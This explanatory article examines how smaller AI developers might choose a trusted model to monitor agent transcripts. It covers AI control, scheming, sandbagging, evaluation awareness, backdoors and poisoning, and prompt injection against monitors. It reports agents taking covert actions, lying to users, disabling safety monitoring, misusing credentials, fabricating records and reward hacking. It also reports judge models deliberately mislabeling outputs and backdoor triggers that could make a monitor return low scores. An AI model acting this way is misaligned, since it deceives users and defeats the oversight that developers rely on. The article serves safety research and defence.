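# Whether AI developers outside the frontier can obtain a trusted model for monitoring

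## What a trusted model is and who needs one

In AI safety, a trusted model is an AI model that its users judge very unlikely to deceive them deliberately, usually because it is too weak to do so successfully. Developers want one to check the work of a stronger model whose intentions are uncertain. Frontier laboratories, the few organisations that train the most capable models, can choose one from their own older and smaller models. A start-up, university group or volunteer software project often has no models of its own to choose from and must find one elsewhere.

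### Why one model checks another

An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a shell, a browser or a code editor. Someone gives it a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads files, runs commands and inspects the results until it stops. A transcript is the record of a run, made up of the instructions, messages, tool calls and results. Many models also write text for themselves before they answer or act, which is called the reasoning trace.

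People cannot read everything AI agents produce. The research organisation METR rates agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a METR time horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what METR could then measure. Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In public software projects, many AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) receive no review, and automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing that does take place, according to research cited in the paper *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went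 through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

The shortage of readers would matter less if a developer could rely on the agent's own account of its work. Safety researchers doubt this because of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. A scheming agent would try to hide its misalignment, whereas most other faults leave visible traces. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI placed models in artificial situations where covert action would help them reach a goal, without telling them to act covertly. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases and its smaller o4-mini in 8.7%. Anti-scheming training cut the rates to 0.4% and 0.3%, but the drop is hard to interpret because the training may have either removed the tendency or taught the models to hide it better. Apollo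 Research also showed that o3 acted covertly less often when it reasoned that it was being tested.

Apollo Research found no sign of models pursuing long-term misaligned goals on their own initiative, and the covert acts were mostly reactions to the immediate situation, so these results fall well short of showing that agents plot against their developers. But deception has since occurred in ordinary work. In October 2026, an OpenAI agent gave its user a false account of what it had done, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

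Developers therefore have a second model, called a monitor, read each agent's transcripts and score how suspicious they are. The developer sets a threshold, and runs that score above it go to a person. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how frontier companies divide this work between the monitor, which flags activity, and human reviewers, who judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond. In the setup GovAI studied, the monitor reads the transcript only after the agent has acted, so it can expose harm but cannot prevent the first instance.

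Two rates describe how well a monitor performs. Its catch rate is the share of bad runs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent runs it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a run raises both. Each rate means little alone, since a monitor that flags everything has a perfect catch rate.

### What "trusted" means

A monitor is also an AI model, so the developer may have the same doubts about it as about the agent. If the monitor were also scheming, it could deliberately give a harmful run a low score, and the developer would see no sign of a problem. The idea of using a trusted model comes from research on AI control, which *Back to Basics* (2026) describes as trying to get useful work safely from a model that may be working against its own safeguards.

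*Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, an Alignment Forum post that set out the distinction, calls a model trusted only if developers are sure it is not treating them as adversaries. A highly capable model may have entirely good aims and still be untrusted, because nobody can show that it has them. *Untrusted monitoring is default trusted monitoring is not*, a later post, likewise usually defines a trusted model as one for which there is strong evidence that it "isn't coherently pursuing long-term misaligned goals", and adds that this is mostly evidence that the model is unable to scheme well.

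Weak models thus end up trusted by default, but that doesn't make them good monitors. *Trustworthy and untrustworthy models* distinguishes between a monitor that lets a harmful run through because it failed to understand it and one that does so deliberately. Calling a model trusted rules out deliberate failure but gives no assurance that the model will understand what it monitors.

### Two conditions that pull apart

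A trusted monitor must be below the trust limit, the capability level above which a model's weakness no longer counts as evidence that it is safe. It must also be capable enough to judge the particular agent it monitors.

The trust limit stays roughly fixed when better agents are released. It depends on how much strategic thinking and knowledge of its own situation a model needs to deceive its overseers, and on how well the overseers can test for those abilities. A new kind of evidence could move the limit. *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* acknowledges that the division into smart untrusted and dumb trusted models would become obsolete if researchers found a way to establish a model's good intentions without relying on its incapacity.

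In practice, the line between trusted and untrusted models is probably blurred. *Untrusted monitoring is default trusted monitoring is not* gives three reasons to doubt that any company will ever draw a clear one. Careful evaluations are expensive to repeat for every small release, publicly stating that a model cannot be trusted is bad publicity, and colleagues honestly disagree. The post predicts that companies will instead test a strong model on the narrow job of monitoring, which is cheaper than proving it trustworthy in general. Many monitors would then be trusted for that task only, which is a weaker standard because the developer relies on the monitor behaving in use as it did in the tests.

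The strength a monitor needs, by contrast, rises with the agent's capability. If an agent alters a few lines in a numerical program, a monitor that cannot work out what the program should compute cannot tell a correction from sabotage, however honest the monitor is. *Back to Basics* notes that the safety of nearly all control methods depends on the quality of the monitor, and cites recent work suggesting that existing tests overestimate how well monitors do against more capable scheming agents.

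Time horizons give a simple way to put the two conditions together. Let A be the agent's time horizon and M the monitor's. The horizon ratio, A divided by M, measures the gap between them. Let R be the largest ratio at which the monitor still catches enough bad runs, and let T be the trust limit, expressed as a time horizon. Then the monitor must satisfy

M ≤ T and M ≥ A / R,

and a suitable monitor can exist only while A ≤ R × T.

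If T were 2 hours and R were 8, for example, an agent with a 4-hour horizon could be monitored by any model with a horizon between 30 minutes and 2 hours. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, only a monitor right at the trust limit would qualify. A 32-hour agent would require a monitor with a 4-hour horizon, which is twice the limit, so no trusted model could do the job. Using a stronger monitor would not help, because it would no longer be trusted. The developer would have to find better evidence of trustworthiness, which raises T, or make a weak model better at monitoring, which raises R. Time horizon is only a rough stand-in here, since the abilities to finish long tasks, to deceive and to spot deception need not grow together.

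Human reviewers eventually face the same difficulty. *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* distinguishes a period when the untrusted model is less capable than people from a later one when it is more capable. In the first period, a monitor mostly needs to flag the right run, because the reviewer can work out what is wrong with it. Once the model is more capable than the reviewer, the reviewer may look at a correctly flagged run and see nothing wrong.

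### Three kinds of developer outside the frontier

How hard the two conditions are to meet depends on which agent a developer runs and how much of the transcript the developer can see. A monitor that can read more of the transcript may work despite a larger capability gap between it and the agent.

Some developers train their own models from scratch but with less money, data or computing power than the frontier laboratories. Their position resembles that of a frontier laboratory a few years ago. Their agents are by definition weaker than frontier agents, so the monitor they need is also weaker and more likely to fall below the trust limit. They can see the full reasoning trace, and they have the smaller and earlier versions they made during development, any of which might serve as a monitor.

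More developers start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Their agent is about as strong as the best open-weight model available, which trails the frontier by some margin. Because the model runs on machines they control, they can read its full reasoning and record its internal activity. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to the company's open-weight models, describes the raw reasoning as meant for analysis and safety research by those who run the models, and advises them to keep it from end users. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* asks whether internal signals could reveal something that text and tool calls miss.

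A full reasoning trace is limited evidence. Apollo Research found traces that used non-standard vocabulary and traces that ran to many pages without reaching a clear conclusion. Fine-tuning adds more uncertainty. When Apollo Research gave o4-mini additional capability training after the anti-scheming training, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. The increase was small and the rate stayed far below the original 8.7%, but a developer who fine-tunes a model cannot assume that the original maker's safety results still hold.

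The remaining developers pay a frontier laboratory for access through an API, a connection over which their software sends requests to a model on the laboratory's computers. They may run the strongest agents on sale, but they see the least of their agents' reasoning. Anthropic's technical documentation in late 2026, *Thinking*, states that "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought". Customers can receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, the default on Anthropic's newer models. On several of these models, a request that tries to elicit the internal reasoning in the answer may be refused. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI also offers an optional summary and withholds the raw text. Google provides what it calls thought summaries.

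Developers once had wider access to models' full thinking. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* still listed one older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that returned its thinking in full, and told customers who needed the same from the Claude 4 models to contact the sales team. When Google replaced raw thoughts with summaries, VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* described the result as a choice between a top-performing but opaque model and a more transparent one.

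A renter's monitor therefore works from messages, tool calls, tool results and perhaps a summary. The laboratory that owns the agent can also examine its reasoning, as OpenAI's internal monitoring does, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Renters have both the largest capability gap between agent and monitor and the least information to make up for it. Many companies will rent a model for their hardest tasks and run a fine-tuned open-weight model for the rest, so they will need a monitor that works for both.

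### An example company

The example of a small hypothetical company helps quantify these problems. Its agents carry out 10,000 runs a month. Each run has 100 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, and is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. One employee can review 100 flagged runs a month.

A single transcript is then 200,000 tokens long, equivalent to roughly 150,000 words of ordinary English prose, and all the runs together come to 2 billion tokens a month. If a monitor reads every transcript once, each dollar on its price per million tokens adds $2,000 to the monthly bill. *Untrusted monitoring is default trusted monitoring is not* disputes the assumption, often made by advocates of trusted monitoring, that weaker models are cheaper. It points out that Claude Opus 4.5 is both cheaper and faster than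 the older Claude Opus 4. The same post considers the cost of running models minor compared with what AI companies pay their staff, but this may be less true of a company with a single reviewer.

The employee can look at 1% of the runs, about five each working day. Nobody can read 150,000 words per run at that pace, so the monitor also has to show which steps caused the alarm. Without a monitor, the employee would have to pick the month's 100 runs at random. If 10 of the 10,000 runs were bad, that sample would include a bad run in only about one month out of ten.

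A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would put about 500 innocent runs in the queue, five times what the employee can review, so most of the flagged runs would go unread. Even at 1%, innocent runs alone would fill the queue. The company must therefore choose a threshold that flags about one run in a hundred, and how useful a monitor is to the company depends on how many of the 10 bad runs score above that threshold.

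## How a model comes to be trusted

Two kinds of evidence can persuade a developer that a model will not deliberately misreport what it reads. Tests may show that the model is too weak to deceive anyone successfully, or people may have watched it behave well for so long that they expect it to continue. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, relate the two by splitting the risk into factors:

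P(harm from scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

Developers can use tests of a model's weakness to judge whether it can scheme, and its record of conduct to judge whether it would. The risk is the chance that it can scheme multiplied by the chance that it would if it could, so a very low value for either is enough. If a developer has good grounds to estimate a 1 in 100 chance that an old model can scheme, the total risk is at most 1 in 100, whatever the model's goals are. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given use. Balesni and colleagues would not base a safety case mainly on a model's good intentions, because researchers disagree about how to make a strong argument of that kind and whether it is possible at all.

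### The inability argument

To scheme, a model needs unintended goals, enough awareness of its situation to know that people oversee it, and the skill to act without their noticing. According to the inability argument, a model that lacks either the awareness or the skill cannot scheme, even if its goals are bad.

According to Balesni and colleagues, a model that schemes must first work out that someone with opposing goals has power over it. It must then choose a response, such as playing along for now or evading the oversight, and carry it out. A model may do this reasoning in plain words, in words with a disguised meaning, or silently in its internal activity. A monitor that returns only a score, with no written reasoning, could scheme only silently, so its developer has less to rule out. However, a score alone doesn't help the reviewer find the suspicious steps.

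Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is an outside review of that case. DeepMind assumed that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human. The company tested Gemini on tasks meant to stand in for each ability and concluded that the model fell short. The reviewers found moderate support for narrow claims, such as that Gemini did not reliably act stealthily on those tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that the model lacks the abilities in general, which is what matters in deployment. The awareness tests covered a narrow range, and the stealth tests overlapped more than one would expect from their number.

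Barrett and colleagues also doubted that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Nobody had hidden anything, but the change had gone through a privileged channel and ordinary controls had failed. A monitor also occupies a privileged channel, and it could give one harmful run a low score without a long plan. It would still have to recognise which run to let through, so tests of awareness probably deserve more weight than tests of stealth for a monitor.

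Gemini 2.5 Pro also shows that whether a model can be trusted depends on the harm in question. OpenAI lists it, alongside o3 and o4-mini, among the models that took covert actions in its tests with Apollo Research, meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to the task. DeepMind's claim concerned severe harm, so the two findings are compatible. But a monitor that withholds or distorts relevant information has failed, so a developer who reads that a laboratory found a model incapable of scheming should check what the laboratory meant by "scheming".

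These judgements roughly indicate the trust limit. In November 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought that frontier models were on the verge of being able to reason about scheming, though only in ways that people could easily oversee. They estimated that the best publicly known agents could do tasks that take a human up to 30 minutes. A cautious developer might therefore set the limit T at about half an hour. With the horizon ratio of 8 from the earlier example, such a monitor could cover agents with horizons of up to four hours. DeepMind's argument, if it holds, would permit a somewhat stronger monitor. More evidence of this kind may follow, since Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now includes a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness.

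### Failing on purpose

The evidence that a model lacks a skill consists of failed tests, but a model can fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When a candidate monitor does badly on a stealth test, it may lack the skill or be hiding it, and evaluators cannot tell which from the score alone. Barrett and colleagues found nothing in DeepMind's case that ruled out sandbagging. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* relied partly on the weak deception abilities of the company's models and acknowledged a related problem, that the company was not highly confident its tests had drawn out everything the models could do.

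Balesni and colleagues discuss several defences against sandbagging. A developer might show that the model is incapable of sandbagging, but this is circular if the test measures the abilities that sandbagging requires. Watching the model's reasoning for signs of intent works only while the model reasons in plain words. Their main proposal is to fine-tune the model on examples of excellent performance on tasks very similar to those in the test, which should make it hard for the model to keep hiding its ability. The examples must come from a source at least as capable as the model really is. The method works less well on long tasks, because the model's own steps soon lead it away from the examples.

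Users of open-weight models have an advantage here because they can fine-tune the weights themselves. Many makers also release a model in several sizes, which allows another check that Balesni and colleagues propose. If scores on a dangerous ability rise with size but then stall or fall for the largest model, the developer should investigate. The comparison is free of confounding factors only when the models differ only in size or computing power.

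Detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, from the outside is still a research problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a test in which a red team trained five models, some to underperform under certain conditions and others as decoys with odd but harmless habits, and a blue team had to tell them apart. It also notes that basic monitoring would probably catch current models if they sandbagged. Some researchers instead use small classifiers called probes to look for traces of deception in a model's internal activity. Probes work differently from model to model and carry over poorly from one type of deception to another, according to the research summarised in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

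The risk that a model will choose to sandbag is a modest worry for the weak models that interest a small developer, because sandbagging takes much of the same awareness and skill as other scheming. A maker could still train a model to look harmless. Balesni and colleagues mention this incentive but leave the case out of their analysis. General weakness is harder to fake, because makers compete on public tests of coding and reasoning and want their models to score well. Poor results across all of those tests are therefore better evidence of inability than a poor result on one test of stealth.

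### Good conduct in tests and in use

The closer a model is to the trust limit, the more a developer has to rely on how it behaves. In December 2026, OpenAI described how it measures alignment, meaning how closely a model behaves as intended. The company runs fixed tests for known faults, such as bypassing an explicit denial of access or hiding an obstacle from the user, and observes models during training and in real work. It also gives auditor agents a large amount of computing power to search for misbehaviour, changing the task each time based on how the model responded. Auditors found models that used other people's credentials to complete a task and models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

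OpenAI acknowledges that fixed tests can miss conditions nobody thought to include, and that its monitors can miss misbehaviour in real work. A few months earlier, the company had paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that the tests before deployment had not captured, as its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts.

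OpenAI also compared how often models respected warnings in tests and in production, meaning real use. The models it compared do a lot of "metagaming", OpenAI's word for reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, beyond anything in the task itself. OpenAI found that metagaming increased while o3 and newer models were learning by trial and error. The models in the comparison respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, although one would expect models that metagame to behave better in tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production. For someone choosing a monitor, this suggests that test results are more useful for ranking candidates than for predicting how often any one of them will misbehave.

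### Evaluation awareness

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. If it then changes its behaviour, the test no longer measures what the model would do in use. The model can behave either better or worse as a result. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes Gemini models taking undesired actions even after reasoning explicitly that the situation was contrived. Often the model had treated the scenario as a puzzle that called for unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences. A model's belief about the test's purpose therefore matters as much as whether it notices the test. OpenAI partly explains its own result in the same way.

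Measured rates of evaluation awareness vary widely. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier GPT-5.5 version, according to Forkast. This measure counts only what a model writes down, so a lower rate could mean that the model is less aware of tests or that it mentions them less often. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes a study by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, which put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39%. Chinese models had been near zero only months earlier, according to South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*.

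The rise in models' recognition of tests weakens both arguments for trusting recent open-weight models. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence when a model may know it is being tested. Recognising a test is also a form of situational awareness, and the inability argument relies partly on models lacking that awareness. A developer may therefore have better grounds for trusting an older open-weight release than its successor.

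More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them from the same point. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* compares this method with a set of deliberately challenging prompts. In 13 cases where the rate of some behaviour changed by a factor of more than 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times. OpenAI notes that the method has a weakness for agents, because another model has to invent the tool responses and inconsistencies in them can reveal the simulation. A monitor avoids this difficulty because it reads a finished transcript, so a developer can give it genuine past runs in exactly the form it will see in use. Only the harmful runs planted among them need to be artificial.

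Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare behaviour. Balesni and colleagues describe a model that takes only one in 10,000 real opportunities to misbehave. A test with 1,000 opportunities would miss this behaviour about nine times out of ten. The example company has 10 bad runs among 10,000 a month, so random lapses by the monitor at that rate would hardly matter. A lapse would coincide with a bad run about once in a thousand months. The danger is a monitor that is generally reliable but lenient towards particular harmful runs.

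Models have failed selectively at judging, a job closely related to monitoring. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* (2026) summarises case studies in which Claude-based judges knowingly gave wrong labels up to 86% of the time when the correct label would have trained away behaviour they endorsed. The setting was unusual, but the result means that a clean record on routine transcripts is weak evidence about cases where the verdict has consequences for another model. A test set for monitors should include some of these cases, particularly if the developer plans to train the agent on the monitor's scores.

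### What a downloaded model may hide

A frontier laboratory that uses its own older model as a monitor knows how that model was made, but someone who downloads a model usually does not know what data the maker used or whether anyone else altered the weights before they were uploaded.

The main worry is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can plant one by slipping documents into the training data, which is known as poisoning. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data containing poisoned documents. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the larger models learned from far more clean text. The planted behaviour was harmless, since the trigger phrase only made the models produce gibberish, so the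 study does not show that a subtle backdoor would need so few documents. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* also says a few hundred documents are enough, and adds that defending against poisoning takes far more work than carrying it out.

The inability argument doesn't protect against a backdoor, because a backdoored model needs no goals, awareness or plan beyond what the attacker supplied. Balesni and colleagues make the same point about "sleeper agents", models that researchers fine-tuned to insert vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions. They suggest that a developer might respond by showing that strict security kept poisoned data out of training, that the model could do no harm even if someone had tampered with it, or that other safeguards would catch the harm. A developer who downloads a model can rarely show anything about its training data.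 Nor can they show that a tampered monitor would be harmless, since even a very weak model can return a low score when a trigger appears.

If a scan for backdoors finds a trigger, the developer has a clear reason to reject the model, but a clean result rules out only the kinds of backdoor the scan could find. A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is easy to spot once the trigger appears, but one in a monitor would produce a low suspicion score, which is also the correct output for nearly every run. Ordinary testing is unlikely to include the trigger by chance, and methods that look inside the model have the same weakness as the probes for sandbagging, which do not transfer well to kinds of deception that researchers have not seen before. In late 2026, a small developer gets more from downloading the model from its original maker, comparing the file's checksum (a short code computed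 from its contents) with the published one, and avoiding modified copies from unknown uploaders.

A modified copy of a model may also be unsafe even if nobody intended harm. Help Net Security describes a model that learned to give insecure coding advice and then produced unsafe instructions in unrelated areas. A developer who fine-tunes a trusted model to make it a better monitor should therefore repeat the tests of its behavior afterwards.

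### Monitors and agents with a common origin

Choosing a monitor from the same base model as the agent adds a risk that tests of the monitor alone may not reveal. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining numbers. The student also became fonder of owls. When the teacher gave harmful answers, the student picked up some of that tendency, again from filtered data. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the data carried patterns that influence only a model with nearly the same starting parameters.

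Developers often fine-tune an open-weight model to make an agent, then train a second copy of the same base model on the agent's transcripts to make a monitor. If the agent has acquired a bad tendency, the monitor might pick it up from transcripts that look innocent. The experiments on this kind of transfer tested simple preferences and general harmfulness, and nobody has shown that it makes a monitor lenient. Still, starting the monitor from an unrelated base model avoids the problem with little extra work.

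A smaller model from the same family is an intermediate case. Its parameters differ from the larger model's, so the experiments give less reason to expect subliminal learning. But the two models probably share much of their training data, including any poisoned data. A trigger that makes the agent behave harmfully could then also appear in the transcript and stop the monitor from flagging that behaviour. Models from different families can still make the same mistakes, which matters most when many projects rely on one monitor.

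Developers who rent their agent from a frontier laboratory and monitor it with an unrelated open-weight model face less risk from shared lineage between agent and monitor. This partly makes up for their limited view of the agent's reasoning.

### Why an honest monitor can still be turned

Trustworthiness, as used so far, concerns what a model would do of its own accord. But a monitor may also fail by following someone else's instructions. NIST, the US standards agency, describes indirect prompt injection as an attack that places malicious instructions in data an AI system will read, such as an email, a website or a code repository.

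A monitor's job is to assess transcripts, which include web pages and files that the agent opened. Any of these could carry an outsider's instructions. The transcripts also include the agent's own text, which a scheming agent could use to address the monitor directly. The monitor has to treat all of this as evidence, not as requests to follow. A weak model may be poor at making that distinction, even if it is entirely honest.

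*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which 464 participants tried to take control of AI agents without the users noticing. They made over 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

On 1 December 2026, the company launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks. Two of them, prompt injection and reward hacking, are relevant to choosing a monitor. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in a task's scoring instead of completing the task. The figures below come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, except the one for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

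| Test | Model | Weights | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | 0.8% |
| Reward hacking | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | closed | 4.1% |
| Reward hacking | xAI Grok 4.7 | closed | 50.9% |
| Reward hacking | Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | closed | 62.8% |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Google Gemini 4 Argon | closed | 2.3% |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Google Gemini 4 Carbon | closed | 2.5% |
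| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 64.7% |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | open | 94.3% |

Gray Swan (2026) gives a slightly different reward hacking range in its own announcement, 0.7% to 9.5% for the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, and names some different OpenAI models.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for reward hacking, but that two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were worse still. Open models were generally more vulnerable to prompt injection. If all 15 attacks had an equal and independent chance of success, Nemotron's result would correspond to a success rate of about 17% per attack, Kimi's to about 7% and Gemini 4 Argon's to under 0.2%. These are only rough equivalents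 because real attacks differ in quality, but a 100-step transcript gives an attacker many places to try.

The figures also reveal a problem with the inability argument, which trusts a model because it is weak. The models that resist injection best are recent frontier models, which are far too capable to trust on those grounds. A developer who chooses a weaker open-weight monitor for its trustworthiness may therefore get one that outsiders can manipulate more easily. How much this matters in monitoring is uncertain, because the tracker measures agents that carry out tasks. An attacker has less to gain from manipulating a monitor that can only return a score, although that is enough for an attacker who wants a low score.

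Gray Swan pays for the public evaluations itself and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI laboratories and developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. The results do not obviously favour Nvidia, whose model came last on prompt injection. According to iAfrica, Zico Kolter, the company's chief scientist, told reporters that people who host an open-weight model themselves want to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in".

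### What a small team can check itself

The most useful test for a small team, and one of the cheapest, is to plant known harmful actions in some of its own agents' past transcripts and see how the monitor scores each one. If the monitor makes no errors on 300 independent cases, the team can be about 95% confident that its true error rate on similar cases is below 1%. In the example company, 300 transcripts come to 60 million tokens, so running the monitor on them costs 60 times its price per million tokens. Preparing convincing harmful cases will cost more. Adding a harmless instruction to ignore a planted action would give the team a first measure of the monitor's resistance to injection.

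Published tools can extend these checks to general conduct. Petri is a framework in which one model invents scenarios and probes another for misbehaviour. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Gram, which is built on Petri and found misbehaviour in about 2–3% of scenarios. The rate rose to as much as 8% when the auditing model tried to provoke misbehaviour, so a team should compare candidates under the same auditor and give little weight to the absolute rate.

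One person can do a good deal with such methods. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested an open-weight model for misalignment, honesty and resistance to manipulation, among other things. He tested it both through its maker's service, with reasoning on and a filter active, and from the published weights at another host, with reasoning off and no filter. He also ran the same tests on three other models for comparison. Testing both configurations is good practice because a developer who downloads the weights does not get the service's filters. The team should test the exact files and settings it will use and repeat the tests whenever it replaces the monitor.

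Most small developers need outside help to test models whose capabilities are near the limit for trust. NIST ran Kimi K3 through a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. Few small companies could build such a test. The result also shows that Kimi K3, though well behind the frontier, is far too capable to be trusted on grounds of weakness alone. Anthropic (2026) included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 in its own misalignment simulations, and small developers can consult these results without repeating the work.

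A full assessment of whether a model is incapable of scheming takes even more work. Barrett and colleagues had six reviewers each spend about one day a week for three months, around four person-months in total, examining one published case for one model, without running new tests. Outside evaluators can also attempt the fine-tuning that might expose sandbagging, but neither they nor the small team can inspect the training data for poison unless the model's maker releases it.

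## How strong a monitor must be

How capable a trusted monitor has to be depends on the agent and on how many false alarms the developer can afford to investigate.

### Catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate

A monitor's suspicion score is usually a number between 0 and 1. Developers often ask the monitor for a probability, but in practice they use the score only to rank runs. For one pairing of monitor and agent that METR tested, a run counted as suspicious at a score as low as 0.12. To set the threshold, the developer scores a set of innocent runs and picks the value that only a chosen share of them, such as 5%, exceed. Researchers compare monitors by their catch rates at that fixed false-alarm rate.

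Suppose the example company's monitor catches 80% of the month's 10 bad runs at a 5% false-alarm rate. The queue then holds 8 bad runs among about 500 harmless ones. The employee has time to read a fifth of the queue and will find one or two of the bad runs by picking at random. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the employee can read nearly the whole queue, but the monitor misses more bad runs because its threshold is stricter.

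A simple model gives an idea of how many. Assume that the scores of innocent runs and of bad runs each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and let d be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Then

catch rate = Φ(d − z)

where z is how far the threshold lies above the innocent average, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a 5% false-alarm rate z is 1.64, and for 1% it is 2.33. A monitor that catches 80% at the looser setting has a d of about 2.49, so at the stricter setting it catches Φ(0.16), or 56%. The queue now contains five or six bad runs instead of eight, but the employee will find about five of them instead of one or two.

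Real scores may not follow bell curves. If a monitor gives hundreds of runs the same score, no threshold will flag exactly 1% of them, and a monitor that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has no threshold to adjust. The company should therefore ask for a finely graded score. It can then rank each month's runs by score and send the top 100 to the employee, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or just below 1%.

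Measuring the catch rate takes a fair number of planted bad runs. If the true catch rate is near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way with 50 planted runs and about 7 with 200.

### METR's test of monitors against agents

In January 2026, METR published early results from SHUSHCAST, a prototype test in which many models took turns as agent and as monitor. Each agent received an ordinary main task and, in some runs, a side task that it had to complete without alerting the monitor. The monitor saw the main task and the transcript, but not the instructions for the side task, and estimated the probability that the agent was doing something other than the main task.

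METR used 6 main tasks, ranging from a two-minute search on Wikipedia to a machine-learning exercise that would take a person several hours. The 9 side tasks took from about ten seconds to two hours. Some were harmless, such as counting the fruits in a list, and others resembled real attacks, such as installing a package with a known severe vulnerability. METR set the threshold for each pairing so that the monitor flagged 5% of the runs that had no side task.

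The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. METR counted a run as uncaught when the agent completed the side task and the monitor did not flag the run. Monitors with longer time horizons caught more runs, and agents with longer time horizons went uncaught more often. The share of uncaught runs rose with the horizon ratio when the monitor could not see the agent's reasoning. This trend is direct evidence for using the ratio to choose a monitor, but METR named no cut-off, so the ratio of 8 in the earlier example remains an assumption.

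A stronger agent can also have a higher uncaught share because it completes more side tasks, even if it is no better at hiding them.

In the transcripts METR read, the weakest monitors sometimes missed the side task altogether. Better monitors usually noticed the unrelated behaviour but fairly often decided it was not suspicious enough to flag. GPT-4o, for example, correctly described an agent's use of a security tool but judged that the tool could be part of the assignment. GPT-5 caught nearly every successful run on the longer and more obvious side tasks. Most of the runs it missed left very little evidence in the transcript, although it also passed one that METR thought a person would find suspicious.

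Seeing the agent's reasoning helped monitors more with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5, the average catch rate across monitors rose 28 percentage points, from 52% with its reasoning hidden to 80% with it visible. METR's summary still gives the gain as "over 50 percentage points", which fits the figures of 30% and 88% that METR replaced in July 2026. For Claude, the catch rate rose only from 72% to 78%. The gain may have been smaller because METR had GPT-5's raw reasoning but only summaries of Claude's, or because monitors already caught Claude most of the time without the summaries.

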